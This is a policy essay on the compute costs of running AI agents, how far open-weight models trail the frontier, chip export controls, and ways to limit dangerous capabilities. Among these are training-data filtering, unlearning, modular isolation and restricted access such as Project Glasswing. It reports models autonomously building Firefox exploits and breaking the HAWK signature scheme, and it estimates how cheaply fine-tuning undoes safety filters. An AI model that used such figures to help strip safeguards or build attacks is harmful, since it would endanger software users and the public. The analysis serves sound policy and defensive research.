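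Nvidia sells the GB300, one of its main data-centre chips, in racks of 72. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, lists 20.7 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory per rack, or about 287 gigabytes per chip. A model with a trillion weights takes up 1 terabyte at one byte per weight, so it fits on four chips with about 150 gigabytes to spare. At half a byte per weight, it fits on two. At an assumed rental price of $5 per chip-hour, one copy on four chips costs $20 an hour, or about $175,000 a year if it runs continuously. Actual prices differ between providers and change often, and the total scales in proportion.

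That copy could serve many users at once, and a single user leaves most of its capacity unused. Each time the chip reads the weights, it can use them to produce a token for everyone it is serving. Epoch AI calculates that, with short requests, the total output of a rack of the older GB200 chips rises until it has about 870 simultaneous users. After that, the chips are doing arithmetic all the time, so extra users only slow each other down.

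Agents are harder to serve because they need more memory as they work. An agent is a session in which a model works through a task on its own, with the result of each step added to the input for the next. The chip stores intermediate results for every token the agent has read so far. In Epoch AI's example, these take up about 280 megabytes after 8,000 tokens and would take up 4.5 gigabytes after 128,000. According to SemiAnalysis, a firm that tests AI hardware, long conversations strain high-bandwidth memory so much that operators have to move some of these results to slower memory.

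The number of chips a group of agents needs is roughly N × r ÷ T, where N is the number of agents, r is the tokens each produces per second, and T is the tokens a chip can produce per second. Epoch AI assumes users want at least 35 tokens per second. It estimates that the 48,000 racks of GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could together produce 500 million tokens per second if every request came with 128,000 tokens of context, and 6 billion if it came with 25,000. That makes T about 145 for long contexts and 1,740 for shorter ones. The trillion-weight model, stored at half a byte per weight, then gives these figures:

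| Use | Chips | Rent per hour | Rent per agent-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, one byte per weight | 4 | $20 | $20 |
| One agent, half a byte per weight | 2 | $10 | $10 |
| 1,000 agents, 25,000 tokens of context | 20 | $100 | $0.10 |
| 1,000 agents, 128,000 tokens of context | 240 | $1,200 | $1.20 |
| 100,000 agents, 128,000 tokens of context | 24,000 | $120,000 | $1.20 |

A task that takes an agent six hours would cost $120 for someone who rents four chips to run it privately, and about $7 on a busy cluster of long-context agents. The true costs could be lower, because real agent software reuses much of the context that Epoch AI's calculation processes afresh for each request, or higher, because few operators keep their chips fully busy. For comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, priced a set of hacking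 tasks at the developers' advertised rates. The average task cost $6.12 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $15.17 with the closed model Claude Opus 4.6.

Using an open-weight model through a hosting company is much cheaper than running it alone, because customers share the hardware. Most users will therefore choose a host, which can keep records and refuse customers. Running the model alone for privacy costs perhaps seventeen times as much, which will deter casual users but probably not serious criminals.

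Newer chips will make the shared price much lower. In *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, Koparkar (2026) reports Nvidia's own measurements, in which its new Vera Rubin racks produce tokens for agents at as little as 1/35 the cost of GB300 racks. If that best case held here, the $1.20 would fall to three to four cents. A faster chip doesn't reduce the number of chips needed to hold one copy, because that depends on memory.

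### Harms that need a few chips and harms that need thousands

Some serious harms need very little hardware. Software makers often publish a security fix in their source code before the update reaches users, and an attacker who studies the fix can work out what was broken. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested whether GLM-5.3 could do this for Firefox. The model built working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the attacks were web pages that could read files from a visitor's computer and send them to the attacker, and the model needed no human help. Epoch AI's researchers couldn't get the same result with Chrome.

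At $5 per chip-hour, $1,000 buys 200 chip-hours, or eight chips for about a day. Governments can't realistically keep eight chips away from every criminal group. They also can't realistically withhold the computing power a person would need to question a model for a few weeks, for example to get advice on making a weapon. If computing power were the only obstacle to such harms, they would spread almost as fast as copies of the model.

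There is little sign of a wave of such attacks so far. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* describes polls in June and September 2026 that found no detectable increase in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident. But a poll of adults would miss most attacks on companies, and both polls came before the Firefox results, which were released in November.

Other harms depend on running many agents for a long time. Someone who wanted 100,000 agents to do AI research, or to break into thousands of networks and keep working inside them, would need about 24,000 chips and a billion dollars a year to rent them. Barnett argues that containing a dangerous model is much harder than preventing its training, because training may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips while the finished model runs on a few. He is especially worried about models that can do AI research, because they could drive progress through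 inference alone. His argument works for the Firefox case. It is weaker for research, because a few chips can run only a few AI researchers, and their experiments need chips too. A group that stole such a model but had only forty chips would be far behind a company with a hundred thousand.

A government could monitor a large population's writing with a small data centre. Suppose it wants a model to read everything that 100 million people write, at 10,000 tokens per person per day. That is a trillion tokens a day, or 11.6 million per second. Epoch AI's estimate for short requests implies that a GB200 rack can read about 3.2 million tokens per second while writing 400,000, so four racks, with fewer than 300 chips, would be enough. Reading takes little computing power because a chip can process a whole document in parallel. Long tasks in which each step depends on the one before take more. The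 government's main difficulty would be getting hold of the messages.

### Where the chips are

Who has the chips matters a great deal for harms that need thousands of them. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the AI computing power shipped since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. Hedlin cites an estimate that the US hosts 75% of the world's capacity. Barnett notes that most of it sits in a fairly small number of large data centres, which makes it much easier to find than model weights.

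The stock of AI computing power is growing quickly. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, reports that capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times while plain computing power grew 2.6 times. The rates differ because an agent's speed depends on how fast chips can read memory and exchange data with each other, as well as on how fast they calculate. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, therefore proposes an index that includes all three.

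Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that hardware produced from 2025 to 2027 could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents using the most capable models. The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper open-weight model. The 24,000 chips in the example are about 0.7% of the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025. A large cloud company could supply them without much trouble to a buyer with a billion dollars and a plausible explanation for the order.

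Chips are nonetheless scarce. Li and Bye treat high-bandwidth memory as the bottleneck in production and base their estimate on projected shipments of it. Epoch AI estimated in May that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year while the capacity to produce them grew 3.4-fold. Such scarcity slows the spread of AI to hospitals and criminals alike, and if anything it favours whoever can pay most.

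Governments can restrict access to computing power selectively. On November 19, 2026, a US Commerce Department rule on remote access to advanced chips took effect. Chinese companies had been able to rent American chips in other countries without importing any, and BIS (2026), the department's export-control bureau, says the rule is meant to stop companies from using such rentals to get around existing restrictions. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), chips now need a licence if they are used in a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries. The rule also requires licences for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for many American companies operating there.

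The design avoids the legal trouble the department had in June, when it treated access to Anthropic's models as an export. The new rule controls the chip, a physical product that someone ships, and attaches conditions to its use.

The rule will probably slow the training of new models. It doesn't affect weights that are already public, which an American company or a Brazilian university can still run on whatever hardware it has. But a Chinese company that trains its models on chips rented abroad would have to find other chips or wait, which could delay its next open-weight release. The length of the delay depends on how strictly Washington enforces the rule and on what "significant" turns out to mean.

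### Why the barrier keeps getting lower

Falling prices are the strongest evidence against relying on compute as a barrier. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of inference at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Even at the slowest rate, the billion-dollar fleet of 100,000 agents would cost about $117 million after one year and $13 million after two. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that no other transformative technology has become cheaper so quickly.

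The fall in cost comes partly from better chips and partly from smaller models that match what larger ones could do a year earlier, which also reflects the falling compute needed for training. Hedlin points out that some open-weight models already run on a personal device. At half a byte per weight, a model with 20 billion weights takes up 10 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop.

Better serving software also lets the same chips do more. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) describes an automated tool that reached three times the peak output of vLLM, a widely used free program, when running the fairly small DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on Nvidia's older B200 chips. doubleAI makes the tool, so it had an incentive to choose a favourable comparison. But a threefold gain would add as much capacity for a company with restricted access to chips as tripling its stock, and customs checks cannot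 stop software from crossing a border.

Compute can still matter even though the price of a given level of ability is falling. In a contest such as hacking, an attacker's success depends on how their tools compare with the defender's. A fleet of agents that costs $13 million in two years' time will face software that defenders have checked with better models. For harms without an improving opponent, such as help with an old and well-understood poison, only the absolute price matters.

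AISI's figures suggest that cheap models save the most money on work well within their abilities. On tasks that DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 both solved every time, DeepSeek cost $0.28 per task and Opus cost $12.50. But in AISI's simulated attack on a company network, DeepSeek did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was not at the frontier of hacking ability when it came out seven months earlier.

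Smuggling also weakens the controls. Stewart reports trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. If a chip with its share of the rack costs $50,000 (another round assumption), that is 60,000 chips, which would fall within Barnett's range for training a frontier model or run about 250,000 long-context agents. That is enough to matter, and Malaysia's place among the five countries in the new rule suggests that Washington agrees. But China would buy far more if it could buy freely. Smugglers charge a premium, supply no repairs, and are easier to catch moving whole racks than single chips.

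### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

Even someone with enough chips has to wait until somebody publishes a model with the ability they want. Several groups estimated this lag in 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a combined index of benchmark scores for general ability. AISI ran its own hacking tests. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested both general and hacking ability. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) used an index of hacking ability that Epoch AI compiles.

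| Who measured | Ability | Open-weight model | Closed model it matched | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days |
| Raschka | General | Amazon Ergo | Claude Fable 5 | 175 days |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
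| AISI | Hacking, long attacks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

Barry's figure, six to seven months for GLM-5.3, is the distance back to the time when the best closed models had the same score.

For each of these estimates, the researcher tests the open-weight model, finds the earliest closed model that did at least as well, and subtracts one date from the other. The results differ mostly because the tests differ. AISI's 70 short tasks test skills such as finding flaws in programs, and each model gets five attempts at each task. Its long attacks take place on simulated networks with no defenders. One attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 did relatively worse on these attacks, though AISI gives that comparison less weight because it has fewer networks than short tasks.

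By Raschka's method, a model's lag behind the frontier is smallest at release and grows by a day each day after that. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on November 4 and 93 days behind on December 3. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when it came out in July and 195 days behind when K3.1 Pro appeared. If one company supplied all the best open-weight models, the average lag would be the lag at release plus half the time between releases. If the November rule slowed that company from a release every six months to one every twelve, the average lag would grow by about three months, even if each new model were as close to the frontier as before. Releases from other Chinese developers would offset some of that increase, unless the same rule slowed them down as well.

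Closed models also exist before they are public, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Every lag in the table would be longer if measured from the day a company first had the ability. This matters for estimating how much warning a government could get from testing unreleased models.

AISI found that open-weight models released between January and September 2025 lagged by 6 to 10 months. In July 2026 it measured a lag of 4 to 7 months, which suggests that the gap in hacking ability had narrowed. AISI doesn't assume this will continue. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had recorded, and it can't predict from its results whether open-weight models will repeat them. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports early evidence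 from a joint test by AISI and CAISI on known flaws in the Chrome browser's V8 engine. K3 did better than GLM-5.2, the previous leader among open-weight models, but fell well short of the best American models. The lag in months can stay the same while the difference in ability grows much larger.

Compute can't fully explain the lag. Amazon runs one of the world's largest cloud businesses, yet Ergo was 175 days behind at release, while Moonshot, which has to work around American chip controls, was 64 days behind. A company's goals and how much it learns from others' models must also matter a lot. A rule that cut Chinese companies off from chips would probably lengthen the lag, but it would be a mistake to expect it to grow in proportion to the chips they lose.

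### Whether the chip supply chain could change

Any control governments have over compute depends on a few companies making the chips. If that were always going to be true, it would be a fixed feature of AI that helps governments, and they could plan on it just as they have to plan around free copying.

Barnett notes that a small number of factories currently produce virtually all high-end AI chips, and that a handful of suppliers make the high-bandwidth memory and the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print circuits on silicon. He thinks a way of making chips without such factories is unlikely to emerge soon, since new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. More companies now design AI chips, and Bogaart and colleagues report that Broadcom, which produces Google's chips, doubled the computing power it shipped between its second and third fiscal quarters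 of 2026. But another designer doesn't ease the bottleneck much if it uses the same factories and memory.

China is the most likely source of a second supply chain. Sharma reports that when DeepSeek released its latest model in the spring of 2026, eight Chinese chipmakers had it running on their hardware the same day. In August 2025 DeepSeek had released a model in a number format it said was meant for the next generation of Chinese chips. That year Malaysia announced a national AI system that used DeepSeek on Huawei chips, but withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure.

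These examples show that Chinese software and Chinese chips work together, which is an achievement, but they are much weaker evidence of how many chips Chinese factories can make. Stewart reports research finding that China is more exposed than the United States to disruptions in the semiconductor supply chain. But every tightening of the controls gives Chinese companies another reason to buy from Huawei and Chinese officials another reason to pay for factories. American policy therefore both preserves and erodes the concentration, and it's hard to say which effect will be stronger over ten years.

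Police who seize a chip deprive its owner of it, whereas the owner of a seized file may have other copies. Chips also go out of date, so a government that missed the early sales can still track most of the stock. If the AI computing power sold each year is 2.5 times that sold the year before, a government that began tracking every new chip today would cover 60% of the world's AI computing power after one year and 84% after two.

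Barnett worries that the absolute number of untracked chips might be enough for a large secret training run, even if they were a small share of the total. As the price of a given ability falls, fewer chips are needed. He judges that widespread proliferation of hardware might be effectively irreversible, while chips that a state has hidden in known programmes could come back under control if the politics allowed it.

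The United States and the allies that host the chip factories and make the equipment can probably keep chip production concentrated for some years, but none of them alone can guarantee this for decades. They could also lose the concentration through bad policy. Barnett points out that states which expect a future ban on advanced AI might stockpile chips beforehand, so a government that talks about controls for years before imposing them may spread the hardware it hopes to track.

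## General-purpose models and the difficulty of separating good uses from bad

Controls on releases and chips are blunt because they determine whether people get a model at all. Most governments would prefer controls that give a vaccine researcher access to a capable model and deny it to a poisoner. People often say such selective control is impossible because AI is "general-purpose" or "dual-use", using the terms interchangeably even though they mean different things.

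### Generality, dual use and indistinguishability

A tool is general if it does many different tasks. An ability is dual use if it serves opposite ends, such as protecting and harming people. Two uses are indistinguishable if an observer can't tell which is happening. These properties often occur together, but not always. A protein language model, which learns from amino acid sequences, isn't general because it can't write a letter or book a flight, but it might help someone design a vaccine or a more dangerous virus. Uranium enrichment is also dual use, but inspectors can usually tell its purpose from the enrichment level.

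Almost all technology is dual use to some degree, as the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe point out in *Dual Use Deception*, yet states have agreed to limits on rockets, aircraft and warships. They argue that dual use hinders arms control mainly by making it hard to get information safely. If military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors have to look more closely, and if the technology is used throughout the army and economy, looking closely exposes more secrets. When both are true, an inspection thorough enough to catch cheating reveals more than the inspected state will accept.

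AI does badly on both counts, so a treaty that banned military AI and allowed civilian AI would be very hard to verify. But Vaynman and Volpe are writing about states monitoring other states. A company that hosts a model sees every request its customers send and can ask who they are. The same use can be fairly obvious to that company but hard for a foreign inspector to detect, and no outsider may see it if it happens on a downloaded copy. Policy can therefore sometimes make uses easier to tell apart by changing who sees what, but it can't stop an ability from serving two purposes.

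### Finding flaws in software

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, is very good at finding security flaws. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and gave the model a prompt that amounted to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program." Many copies of the model worked in parallel on different files, and a final copy checked whether each reported flaw was real and serious. One flaw was 27 years old and let an attacker remotely crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The run that found it cost under $50, though the researchers paid nearly $20,000 for all thousand runs.

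A defender and a criminal looking for flaws in software would type the same prompt. The next step is often the same too, because a defender may write an exploit, a program that uses a flaw to break in, to learn how serious the flaw is. Models have also become much better at writing exploits. In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that its Opus 4.6 model was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, which suggested that models might be better at the defender's part of the work. Given flaws it had found in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, Opus 4.6 wrote a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while the later Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

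Carlini and colleagues say that nobody explicitly trained the model to hack, and that the skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working alone, which also made the model better at patching. Outsiders can't easily check a company's account of its own training, but this one is plausible, because a program's flaws are mistakes in code, which good programmers notice. If it is right, leaving hacking out of the training won't prevent a strong coding model from being able to hack.

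After finding a flaw, a defender has to report it, write a patch and get people to install it, while an attacker needs only one unpatched machine. But defenders usually know their own systems better. Kapoor and Narayanan cite as a precedent fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of random inputs until something crashes. For years, fuzzers have found flaws at a scale no human could match, and anyone can download them. Defenders, who paid for much of their development, gained more from them than attackers did. Carlini and colleagues expect the same of language models in the long run, but think attackers could have the advantage at first if companies release the models carelessly. The order in which people get access is therefore important.

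### Knowledge about pathogens

Dangerous knowledge is easier to separate out in biology. Most of what biologists know, such as how photosynthesis, heredity or muscles work, would be of little help in making a virus spread faster. A developer can therefore hope to remove the dangerous knowledge from a model and still leave it useful to most biologists.

Good uses can be only partly separated from bad ones. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) notes that vaccine makers and weapon makers need some of the same knowledge. Removing that knowledge from a model protects the public from poisoners but also withholds it from virologists. The model becomes narrower, and the knowledge is still dual use.

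Removal is nonetheless worth more in biology than in software. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) observes that companies with early access to Mythos could patch their own code before attackers had a similar tool, and that a few weeks might have been enough. Developing vaccines and stockpiling protective equipment take much longer, so a head start of a few months, which helps a lot in securing a browser, does very little to protect a population without immunity.

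### The attack on HAWK

A digital signature lets a computer check that a message or website is authentic. Large quantum computers, if anyone builds them, would break most of the signature schemes in use, so in 2022 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked cryptographers to propose new ones. One proposal, HAWK, had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found a much better attack on it in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000 in usage costs.

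HAWK's security depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that an efficient way of finding a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would allow an attack, but nobody knew whether such a symmetry could be found efficiently in HAWK's lattice. Two copies of the model worked on the idea together, and although one dismissed it too early, the other made it work. The attack effectively halves the key's strength. Breaking the smallest version had seemed to take about 2^64 steps and now takes about 2^38, or 67 million times fewer. Larger keys are still impractical to break, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to be as secure as its designers intended, and its short keys were much of its appeal. The researcher who supervised the work knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattices, and mostly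 helped with project management.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on July 28. According to PostQuantum.com, the designers withdrew HAWK the next day. Nobody was using HAWK, so no one's bank account or email was at risk. NIST publishes its candidates so that people will try to break them. The same discovery about a scheme in use would let a criminal forge signatures.

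The work was good because HAWK was still a candidate and because the researchers told its designers first. Someone who saw only the model's calculations would have known neither fact and couldn't have said whether the work was good or bad. Training a model to accept good requests and refuse bad ones is hard because the facts that distinguish them are often outside the conversation. Anthropic concedes that it is not yet clear what researchers should do if a model breaks a system that people rely on.

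### How developers filter training data

A model gets most of its knowledge of viruses from documents about viruses, so a developer can leave those documents out of pretraining, the long first stage of training on ordinary text. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of this approach. Publishing a test of real weapon-making would be reckless, so the paper used WMDP-Bio, a public set of expert-written multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge without being very dangerous themselves.

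The filter has two stages. A language model extracted a list of telltale terms from 24,453 documents on the unwanted topics, and a simple program then scanned all the training data and kept every document with fewer than two of those terms, about 92% of the total. A small classifier, trained on nearly 200,000 labelled examples, could then read the remaining 8%, estimate how likely each document was to contain unwanted material, and drop those above a threshold. Running the classifier took less than 1% as much computation as training a model.

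The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and 550 billion tokens of training data. One was trained on unfiltered data. The strictest filtering removed everything the word list flagged, without using the classifier. A milder version used the classifier for the last 50 billion tokens to restore harmless science that the word list had flagged by mistake.

A model can beat chance on the original WMDP-Bio test without knowing any biology, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46% and random guessing would score 25%. So the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and in a second test they had the model rate each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on the second test, and their scores on general knowledge and common sense didn't noticeably fall.

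O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a narrower set of text. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of the kind of text filtered out of their training data. That was more than ten times as much as models could withstand when developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text quickly undid that suppression but had no effect on the filtered models.

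The experiment has limits that matter for policy. The models were small, weaker than other open models of their size, and not trained to follow instructions. A multiple-choice test measures knowledge of facts, which is far from the ability to carry out an attack. The filtered models also did well when given a scientific abstract that contained the answer, and an agent with a search engine can find such abstracts for itself. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could run the same search without the model, which is fair for simple facts. But a strong model can also combine what it reads in twenty papers, so filtering will probably become less effective as models improve.

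Filtering training data seems to work for precise knowledge but not for attitudes. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text sometimes got models that were easier to prompt into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because growing a pathogen requires specialised knowledge and being rude does not.

### What it takes to undo a filter

Restoring knowledge that was filtered out of a model's training data takes computing power and suitable text. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, calculate that one of the fine-tuning runs in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50. The text may cost much more. Making the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and a dangerous collection would take rarer expertise. But if one expert assembled such a collection and posted it online, everyone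 else would need to pay only for the fine-tuning.

Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models of up to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Leaving these out made the larger models worse at predicting viral proteins and their mutations but barely changed performance on other proteins. The cost of restoring the lost performance started very low and rose with model size, reaching $47 to $79 of chip time for the largest model.

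Two later experiments made filters harder to undo. In one, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens, because a useful article may contain a single dangerous sentence. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve knowledge of biology, a neighbouring field. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with 1/7,000 of the computation. When they filtered whole documents instead, the equivalent fraction was about 1/30.

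Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further by using some of the removed medical documents to adjust the model's weights every 50 steps of ordinary training, in the direction that made its predictions of medical text worse. A model with about a billion weights then needed 2.09 million tokens of fine-tuning to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The advantage over filtering alone grew from threefold in their smallest model to twentyfold in this one. But 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the tokens used in pretraining. At six operations per weight per token, fine-tuning on them takes about 1.3 × 10^16 operations, less than a minute's work for a modern data-centre chip.

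### Removing or isolating knowledge in a trained model

Unlearning means adjusting a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge. It takes much less compute than retraining from scratch but is much less effective, because most of the knowledge stays in the weights and a little fine-tuning can bring it back. Some researchers therefore design the training so that the unwanted knowledge is concentrated in one part of the model, which they can then delete.

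Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, set aside a small part of a network for biology. They let articles labelled as biology change only that part during training, then set its weights to zero. This slowed learning of general knowledge by 6%. It worked better than filtering when data was badly labelled, because unlabelled biology articles mostly changed the same part of the network anyway. That is useful because labelling is hard. Shilov and colleagues note that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. It would therefore throw out about 125 harmless documents for every 98 hazardous ones it caught.

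| Researchers | Weights | Removed knowledge | Fine-tuning needed to restore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Stand-in for bioweapons | Filtering resisted up to 305 million tokens |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology | Unlearning 13 million tokens; filtering 85–92 million; isolation and deletion 92 million |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | Medicine | Filtering 0.10 million tokens; filtering plus unlearning 0.15 million; suppression during training 2.09 million |
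| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Viral proteins | Filtering 12–20 chip-hours |

Filtering looks strong in one row and weak in another because the researchers removed different amounts of text and set different standards for recovery, so the figures are comparable only within a row. Unlearning adds little in either test that includes it.

Roland and colleagues used isolation to let one model serve several groups of users. To a network of 800 million weights, they added small modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Text from each field always trained that field's module but trained the shared network only half the time. Switching off a module after training removed most of the model's skill in that field, about as well as training a separate model without the text. A company could leave the virology module on for approved laboratories and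 off for everyone else. It could also publish the weights with that module deleted, and restoring the skill would then take roughly as much work as adding it to a model trained without virology text. Roland and colleagues tested this only against a modest attacker with half a million tokens of text.

*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes leaving dangerous knowledge in a model and training it to use that knowledge only when a special marker precedes its answer. The company's servers add the marker, and a user who types it gets a refusal. This preserves the knowledge for trusted customers with almost no loss, but it does not work for an open-weight model, because anyone running the weights can add the marker.

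All these methods have political as well as technical drawbacks. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) argues that a filter for dangerous biology can also remove whatever else a government dislikes. A model trained without any text about a massacre can't provide information about it, and its users may not notice the gap. A law requiring filtering should therefore define the subjects narrowly and have someone outside government check what developers remove.

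### Specialist models

A developer can also avoid generality by training a model for one job. Specialist models are often much smaller than general ones, so they are cheaper to train and run. They may be sufficient for tasks such as predicting the shape of a protein or the path of a storm.

Narrow models avoid the dangers that depend on breadth, so a weather model can't write an exploit. But narrowness doesn't remove dual use and can concentrate it. Maiwald and colleagues warn that biological models could help people design new pathogens, and developers usually publish these models' weights. The developers of two such models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, chose to leave many viral sequences out of the training data. The $80 result suggests that this precaution stops few people beyond those who lack the skill or data for fine-tuning.

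Specialist models also have trouble with work that crosses fields. Someone running a clinical trial has to read papers, write code, analyse data and email hospitals. A general model does all of this in one session, while a set of specialist models needs software to choose among them and pass results along. If that software relies on a general model to choose, the whole system is general-purpose too.

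### Restricted access to the strongest models

Project Glasswing leaves the model as it is and limits who can use it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview so that they could repair important software before others had a similar tool. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that these organisations found over 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks. Anthropic said that nobody, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a public release. On June 2 *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members. A week later the company publicly released Fable 5, a model of the same class.

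Finding flaws was easier than fixing them. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of them maintained by volunteers. By May it had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, of which 75 (14%) had been patched. Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies fixed their own code much faster, using another Anthropic model to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. A head start therefore helps organisations with paid engineers more than it helps the volunteers whose code those organisations use.

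The security expert Bruce Schneier objected in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic withheld the details. Some secrecy is unavoidable because publishing details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers, but it means outsiders have to take the totals on trust. In the best check so far, security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, examined a sample of 1,752 flaws that the model had rated serious. They found that 91% were real, though only 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. Schneier was wrong, at least about hacking in general, to deny that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. According to Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute found it to be the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks.

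Restricted access also gives one company a lot of power over who can defend themselves. Kapoor and Narayanan worry about schools, hospitals and small government agencies, which have weak defences and are unlikely to be chosen as partners. Safety testers can also lose access. In September, Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that the AI Security Institute had, for the first time, been left out of tests before an Anthropic release. A government that relies on restricted-access programmes for its defence might want a right to join them.

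The programme has since become permanent. TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the November version, which is again the public model (now Fable 5.2) without its cyber and biology safeguards. It costs the same per token, but only organisations doing security or life-sciences work can apply for it. Anthropic therefore sells one general model and decides which customers can use it without those safeguards. This partly avoids the problem that HAWK illustrates, because a company that has checked a customer knows something about the customer's purpose that it could not learn from a prompt. The check can still fail if a customer lies or has its account stolen, and the arrangement protects people only until another developer publishes a model of similar strength.

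### Why developers keep building general models

The training method favours generality. A model learns to predict text of every kind, and nobody has to decide in advance what it should be able to do. Rathi and Radford describe pretraining as giving models capabilities more or less indiscriminately, and later training as only drawing them out. To make a narrower model, a developer has to do the extra work of filtering the training text, which also removes some useful text.

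Cost also favors a single general-purpose model. A developer pays for training once and can sell the result to lawyers, programmers and chemists. Training five models on different selections of data costs about five times as much, and each version needs its own chips while it runs. If a version with a trillion weights needs at least two chips, five versions need at least ten, even when most are idle. The modules of Roland and colleagues reduce the training cost to that of one model, which already weakens the part of this argument that rests on training.

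The harder problem is that customers pay for the abilities that cause concern, such as writing and debugging code, and Leicht and Phillips-Robins list biological research among the leading laboratories' main goals. A company might give up bioweapon knowledge without losing many customers, but it wouldn't give up programming, and a government that forced it to would remove most of the product's value. Generality is therefore close to fixed, given the losses a government would accept, but developers can still leave out particular bodies of knowledge. One unfiltered open-weight model of similar strength would undo much of the benefit of filtering, though, so the main developers in every leading country would need to follow any filtering rule.

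### How law confines other general tools

Governments already have to manage general tools that they cannot make harmless. They do this by regulating who uses a tool, where and for what, rather than by changing the tool. Nobody has designed a car that bank robbers cannot use, so the law restricts who may drive, keeps cars off pavements and punishes people who use them for crimes. Similarly, hospitals can give patients morphine that would be illegal on the street.

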